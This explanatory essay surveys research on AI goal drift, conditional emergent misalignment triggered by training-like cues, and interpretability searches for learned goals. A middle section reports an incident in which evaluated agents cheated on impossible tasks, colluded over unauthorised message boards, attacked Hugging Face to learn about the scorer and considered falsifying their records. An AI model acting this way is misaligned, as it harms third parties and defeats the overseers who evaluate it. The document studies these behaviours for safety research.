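*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike and colleagues measured it by comparing how an agent acts under pressure with how it acts when left alone. If it puts 80% of its available money into stocks that suit its goal when left alone, but 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. They tested four models from 2024. Agents given a simple instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those given a simple instruction to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

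Some of this drift may have been a reasonable change of belief. An email from an investor worried about emissions is evidence about what the fund's owners want, and an agent trying to serve the owners should take it into account. Drift fell significantly in every case when Arike and colleagues told the agents that the assigned goal was their only one and that they should completely ignore the other. With this instruction, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to the assigned goal for more than 100,000 tokens. The instruction left much less doubt about what the agents' employer wanted, without giving them new tools or market data.

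Agents drifted further from profit goals than from emissions goals, which uncertainty doesn't so easily explain. They may have learned a preference for environmental goals that the simple instruction only partly overrode. Arike and colleagues also found that agents became more likely to continue patterns in the record of earlier actions as it grew longer.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025 in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They found almost no drift from profits over the 30 quarters, except in GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund and drift, and gave its record to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to drift further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually seemed to recognise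 the assigned goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to that goal.

In the handover, the new model inherits a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, evidence that someone at the fund found them acceptable, and the record of a manager who gave in to pressure. An experimenter could separate their effects by giving one model the bad portfolio without the record, and another the record with a good portfolio.

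A related experiment suggests that the portfolio explains part of the effect. Menon and colleagues told agents to minimise emissions for a time and then return to maximising profits. GPT-4o mini missed the change. When newer models took over from it, most of them put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. A model that had adopted the wrong goal would have put the new money into low-emission stocks too. Menon and colleagues still count keeping the inherited stocks as drift, because the instructions said to use the whole budget, including the value of existing holdings. In the earlier handover test, leaving out that explicit requirement made GPT-5 mini worse at pursuing profits but made little difference to most other models.

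Menon and colleagues also changed the assigned goal directly. After an agent had maximised profits for 15 quarters, they rewrote its original instructions to make minimising emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons first was also good at switching. This fits the explanation that the standard version had not noticed the new instructions, though the researchers could not rule out that it had chosen to keep maximising profits.

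A model's preference for one source of instructions over another did not explain the results. When a user message directly contradicted the main instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, while Qwen3-235B was more likely to keep its assigned goal. Yet Qwen3-235B was more likely to drift in several of the other tests. The effect of an inherited record also varied greatly between the fund and a simulated hospital, where agents decided which patients to treat first. Menon and colleagues ran most tests only ten times, and newer models have since replaced those they used.

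### Misbehaviour that returns with the training context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that one odd request about formatting could change a model's behaviour, whereas the context in the handover experiments was a record of many quarters. They studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad examples. They tested three ways to prevent it: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. All three greatly reduced or eliminated misbehaviour on the usual questions, but some of it returned when the questions resembled the bad examples.

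In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when the researchers said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they changed this to a fishing trip.

The researchers also trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write the answer as a Python string, which is text inside a program. With only 20% insecure code in training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

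Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the Python instruction, which was still about ten times the rate without it.

The Python instruction doesn't give the model a useful new option, since the model could already write harmful text without it. The instruction also contains no information about the user that would make a harmful answer more suitable. So neither a new option nor a new belief about the user's wishes easily explains the change.

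The experiments with prompts added during training make the second explanation even less likely. In one of them, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless facts from Hitler's biography, all written as the assistant's answers about itself in an unusual format. During training, they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which gave the model an innocent reason for the strange answers.

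Later, the researchers asked the model its name in the same format. It rarely said Hitler without the added instruction, but almost always did with it. It also said Hitler in a substantial share of cases when they told it never to adopt unexpected characters. If the model had treated the instruction as information about what the user wanted, this version should have had the opposite effect. The model seems to have responded more to the similar wording of the two instructions than to their meaning.

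This could still be called a change of belief, in which the model came to expect the kind of exchange it had seen in training. But that would be a belief about which answers usually follow such a prompt, which would be hard to distinguish from a habit that the prompt activates. Shard theory predicts that habits like this depend on how closely the prompt resembles training. It explains the breadth of their content less well than a change of character does, because the insecure-code training rewarded nothing like the harmful advice and offensive opinions that appeared later.

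Dubiński and colleagues combine the two ideas and suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which certain features of the prompt bring out. This describes most of their results well, but the Hitler experiment counts against a simple version of it. With the added instruction, the model almost always gave its name as "Hitler", but the share of misaligned answers to the usual questions rose only from 6% to 13%. Although some of those questions give even a terrible person little opportunity for a misaligned answer, the instruction changed the model's stated name far more than its conduct. The character a model claims to be is therefore an unreliable guide to its aims.

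The triggers also vary widely. When told to be funny while role-playing, some copies of the model never said Hitler, and others did so in up to 90% of answers. When a different instruction was used during training, only near copies of that instruction made the model say Hitler again. Training GPT-4.1 on bad answers it had written itself, rather than another model's, roughly halved the misbehaviour that the original instruction could trigger. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but a clean result on standard questions is not good evidence that they have removed it.

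### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident left unusually detailed records of what the agents did and the reasons they gave, although nobody had set it up as an experiment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

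Each agent had to break into a test program through a specific weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that no other approach would count. The creators of the test estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

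A false belief explains much of what the agents did next. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. But after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked.

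Correcting this belief would probably have prevented the attack but not the cheating, because an agent that knew how OpenAI scored the test could still have submitted the flag straight away and passed a task it had not done. The belief determined how the agents cheated, but it does not explain why they were willing to cheat.

Their options also changed on the morning of 11 July, when one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and told the others. The share of agents on the message board that had taken part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. The instructions had not changed, and the agents had been interested in the scorer for days, so the rise seems to have happened because they gained a new option that they already had a use for.

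Evidence about their goals comes from METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
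| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of them appeared to be motivated mainly by understanding or reaching the scorer, and about 30% by finding solutions or other agents' records. This suggests that the agents had learned the goal of getting a passing score, whereas the intended goal was to break into the program in the specified way. An agent that wanted to follow the instructions could have reported that the task was impossible, but these agents tried to make it look as though they had followed the instructions.

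However, a goal of passing one's own task doesn't fully explain why agents shared their discoveries freely, or why some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances to gather information for the group. Some of them believed the scorer would already reject them because they had seen the flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. Others helped despite having something to lose. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations. They may therefore have treated a request from another agent as an instruction, or have come to value helping other agents for its own sake.

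The message board may also have influenced which character the model was playing. An agent that joined it found hundreds of others cheating, often enthusiastically, much as the newer models in the investment fund inherited the record of a manager who had drifted. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This behaviour is equally compatible with a change of character and with an unchanged agent that took its peers' behaviour as evidence about what was acceptable.

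The agents do not seem to have believed the attack was permitted. METR found many that wrote that it was outside the scope of their task, and some that questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another asked the group whether to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative. These concerns rarely stopped agents from continuing the attack. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

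The agents' awareness of being in a test led them to direct their efforts towards the scorer, whereas a system that hides its faults from evaluators might be expected to behave well. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, almost always to deceive the automated scorer rather than the people running the test. They showed no such interest in hiding their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR does not know why, but suggests that the agents may have learned in training that scorers ignore reasoning.

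An impossible task, a false belief about the scorer and a shared channel all seem to have contributed to the attack, which might not have happened if any one of them had been missing. The false belief came from a paper about this particular test, but a shared channel could easily appear elsewhere. Several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and people have reported similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

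METR's conclusions about motives are uncertain because its staff relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and did not have time to check the table of reasons in detail. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The obvious next step would be to rerun the same tasks with a true description of the scorer, or without the shared channel. METR could not do this with the research model because it did not have access to the model, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers did not have access either.

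## Whether goals can be found inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can rerun it under different conditions and also look inside it. When a network processes an input, its units produce numbers called *activations*, and its next action depends on them. If the delivery robot heads for the hospital because it has the goal of getting there, a representationalist would expect some of those numbers, or the weights that help produce them, to stand for the hospital and help steer the robot.

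### Reading activations and changing them

The probes that read the board from Othello-GPT's activity show how such a search begins. An experimenter runs the network on many inputs for which she knows the right answer, records the activations, and trains a classifier to predict the answer from them. A linear probe, the simplest kind, gives each possible answer $k$ a score

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot h,$$

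where $h$ lists the activations and $w_k$ lists the weights that the probe has learned for that answer. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. The robot's activations might reveal whether it is raining because rain changes the camera image, even if rain never affects its route. A probe for the hospital might instead be detecting the church next door. A large probe might compute the answer itself from activations that contain little more than a copy of the image.

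As with Othello-GPT, changing the activations shows whether the network uses what the probe found. One way is to add a multiple of some direction $v$ to them,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and let the network carry on from there. If $v$ is the probe's direction for "school" and the robot now drives to the school, the later layers must respond to that direction. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, relates the two methods to two ideas in the philosophy of mind. On one, what a state represents depends on the information it carries, and so on what causes it. On the other, it depends on how the system uses the state, and so on what the state causes. Probing tests the first and intervention tests the second. Philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

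Interventions can mislead too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that several interventions can have the same effect on behaviour, so the shared effect doesn't identify a single internal representation. An experimenter might push the robot towards the school through a pathway it never uses by itself. The paper proposes a stricter test, using a model that tracks a changing state. If an edit sets the state to 5 and the next move adds 2, the model should then output 7.

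### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network controlling one of the simulated mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze.

The researchers first tested the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they allowed for path length. The mazes have no loops, so only the path affects how long the trip takes. The mouse seems to have been drawn to cheese that looked close. A defender of the stable-goal view could reply that the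 mouse always wanted cheese quickly and was bad at judging distances.

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with high activations wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations in one maze with those from another. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore affect the mouse mostly by encoding the position of the cheese, though they must also encode something else.

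Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5 often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and go to the part of the maze matching that activation. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

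The researchers could also weaken the mouse's attraction to the cheese or strengthen its attraction to the corner. They recorded how the network's activations changed when they put cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was choosing where to go. This made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it had no effect.

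Turner supervised the study, and supporters of shard theory count it as evidence for the theory. The mouse was drawn both to cheese and to the place where cheese used to be, and it was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was nearby. Supporters expect context to activate learned values in this way. They also expected each goal to consist of smaller parts that an experimenter could alter separately, and individual channels in the network did have different effects.

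The interventions are weaker evidence for shard theory than the choices at the fork. Raising an activation in a cheese-tracking channel makes the mouse act as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot, but a mouse with one fixed goal of reaching cheese would do the same if it were tricked into believing cheese was there. On that reading, the researchers changed the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, and whatever makes it want cheese lies in the later weights that turn that belief into movement. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese direction was often equivalent to stopping the network from seeing the cheese, which fits this reading well.

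### Plans in a box-pushing game

The mouse could reach the cheese without planning the whole route. Two studies from 2025 found evidence of plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These networks learned by trial and error, and unlike PlaNet they had no separate transition model to plan with.

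Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The main probes took as input only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, and had 160 parameters. They did far better than probes given the board itself, so they were probably not solving the puzzle on their own. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved, as one would expect if the agent was still working out its plan.

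They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The researchers added the probes' direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where that route began. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time when the choice concerned its own path, and 56% to 81% when it concerned a box's path. Adding random directions of similar size succeeded 28% to 34% of the time for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for a box's path.

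Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan of a similar network directly from its channels, without probes. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box down. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as plan channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%.

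The channels were also better than probes for redirecting the agent. Interventions on the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

Researchers traced how the network builds a plan. Its weights start paths at the boxes and the targets and extend them square by square until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The weights that extend a path encode where each move leads, so the network has learned part of a transition model.

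Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has also learned a measure of value that differs from its training reward. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the activations along a path do not weaken as the path gets longer. The agent prefers short routes only because the two ends of a short path meet first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a 2019 term for a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

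This is better evidence of a learned goal than the cheese channels. The network receives no instructions, yet across many levels its weights build paths that lead boxes to targets. The results show more about how the network pursues this goal than about what the goal is, since the network might be responding only to the targets' colour or shape.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a text map of a grid, with letters marking its position and the goal, and prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open spaces to dense mazes. The researchers made ten grids of each kind and ran the model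 ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs.

The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. They were optimal 100% of the time on open grids and 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. The researchers then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. An agent that habitually moved right, as the coin agent may have done, would have failed this test.

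Objects that looked like goals did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. However, only about 3% of its moves in these grids were non-optimal, and some of those would approach the key by chance. In grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

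Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its prompt did not fully override this association. A shard theorist would say much the same. But the prompt offers a simpler explanation, because it described how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door. A model that gave too little weight to whether there was a door would collect keys because of its instructions. Repeating the test with an attractive object that the prompt never mentions would help distinguish these explanations.

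To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason, and again after it finished reasoning.

| What the probe had to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower |
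| Distance to the goal | off by 3.2 steps on average | off by 2.7 steps on average |

Before reasoning, the probes found 83% to 99% of goal squares and 72% to 100% of the agent's positions, depending on grid size, but they also marked neighbouring squares. Their single best guesses for the goal and the agent were each less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. After reasoning, the probes read the map less accurately and the next move more accurately. Random guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and five in a row 0.1% of the time. The 0.1% baseline is too easy to beat because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares.

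These probes were nonlinear. A linear probe identified only 39.1% of squares on grids where the nonlinear one identified 75.7%, so the nonlinear probe may have computed part of the answer itself.

Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the maps that the probes recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the recovered map. The researchers infer that many failures came from an imprecise internal picture of the grid, which would make the model more like the misinformed delivery robot than one that gives deliveries little weight. This may be right, but the recovered map is an imperfect guide to that internal picture. About 87% of all the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the recovered map.

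The intervention tests were mostly negative. The researchers moved the goal or the agent so that different moves became optimal, then copied activations from a run on one version of the grid into a run on the other. Copying them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them in every layer always did, but when this includes the activations for all the text describing the grid, it is close to showing the model the other grid. The activations therefore contain the goal's position, but the study did not find a single layer where changing it redirects the model. By contrast, changing one activation was often enough to redirect the mouse.

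### Targets in the prompt and goals in the weights

Even a successful intervention on the goal square would have revealed only the model's representation of a target named in the prompt. The learned goal is whatever makes the model pursue the square it is given, and it should still be there when the next prompt names a different one. Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment and which a network would encode in its activations, from *dispositional* ones, which persist while inactive and which it would encode in its weights.

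The best evidence of an occurrent goal in a language model comes from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which studies programming problems with several sub-tasks. The next sub-goal, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, appeared in the output of a few attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. When the researchers copied this activity into a problem in another programming language, the model performed the same operation using different code, which would not happen if the activity encoded only a memorised sequence of words.

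The model also kept representing the sub-goal while writing the code for it. This is puzzling because a language model of this type can carry an internal state forward for only a limited number of words. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* proposes that the model keeps rereading the task in its prompt, compares it with the progress so far, and pursues whatever remains. If so, part of the goal is in the prompt, and the weights contain a general tendency to look for a task and carry it out. That would fit the behaviour of the models in the simulated investment fund that switched to minimising emissions as soon as someone rewrote their instructions.

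Character traits are a better place to look for something that persists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which researchers can extract automatically from a written description of a trait. They collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

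Adding this direction to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, including when fine-tuning introduced the trait by accident. Developers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. Other researchers extracted ten such directions, one for each end of the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, and found that the directions could be combined.

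These results support the persona view's claim that a model represents traits that affect its behaviour. They are weaker evidence of what a character wants, since an impatient surgeon and an impatient burglar have different aims. Chalmers makes a related point about a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was being sycophantic. A model can flatter people without having the goal of flattering them, or even the concept of flattery.

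None of these studies isolates a learned goal that persists across contexts in a language model. The maze and Sokoban studies come closer, because the networks' weights lead them towards cheese or targets across levels, but each network does this only within a single game.

### What a full demonstration would need

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that a parcel is at the hospital or wanting it to be there. He calls this *propositional interpretability* and sets the long-term challenge of *thought logging*, or keeping a running list of a system's most important attitudes. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move would probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

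Finding the concept "hospital" in the delivery robot's network would not be enough to identify its goal, because the same concept occurs in "take the parcel to the hospital" and "keep the parcel away from the hospital". Finding the proposition "the parcel is at the hospital" would not be enough either, because the robot could believe it or want it to be true.

Whether a representation is a goal or a belief depends on how the robot uses it. Chalmers relies on much the same definition of desire as Stalnaker. Suppose an experimenter thinks she has found the robot's goal and changes it from "hospital" to "school". If she is right, the robot should drive to the school from any depot and find another route if the road is closed. It should also still give the hospital's correct address when asked. If it drove to the school and reported that the hospital was there, she would have changed a belief.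 To show that the goal was persistent, she would need to get the same results with different parcels and instructions.

Chalmers also explains why probing does not obviously extend to goals. Training a probe requires knowing the right answers. The researchers who probed Othello-GPT knew where every piece was, but nobody has an independent record of a network's goals. Labels based on behaviour would bring back the red door problem, because if a probe were trained on trips to a hospital with a red door, researchers could not tell which goal it was detecting. A model's written reasoning sometimes states a goal, but Chalmers notes that such reasoning is often inaccurate and incomplete.

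Researchers could get better labels by training models to have different goals. The two charter-trained models in Baines and colleagues' trading world would be good candidates, because they had about equal knowledge of the charter but only one usually followed it. A probe could not tell them apart just by detecting that knowledge. It might still detect an accidental difference between two training runs, so researchers would need many such pairs. If transplanting the detected difference into the models that usually didn't follow the charter made them follow it on unfamiliar kinds of voyage, researchers would have good evidence that they had found a goal.
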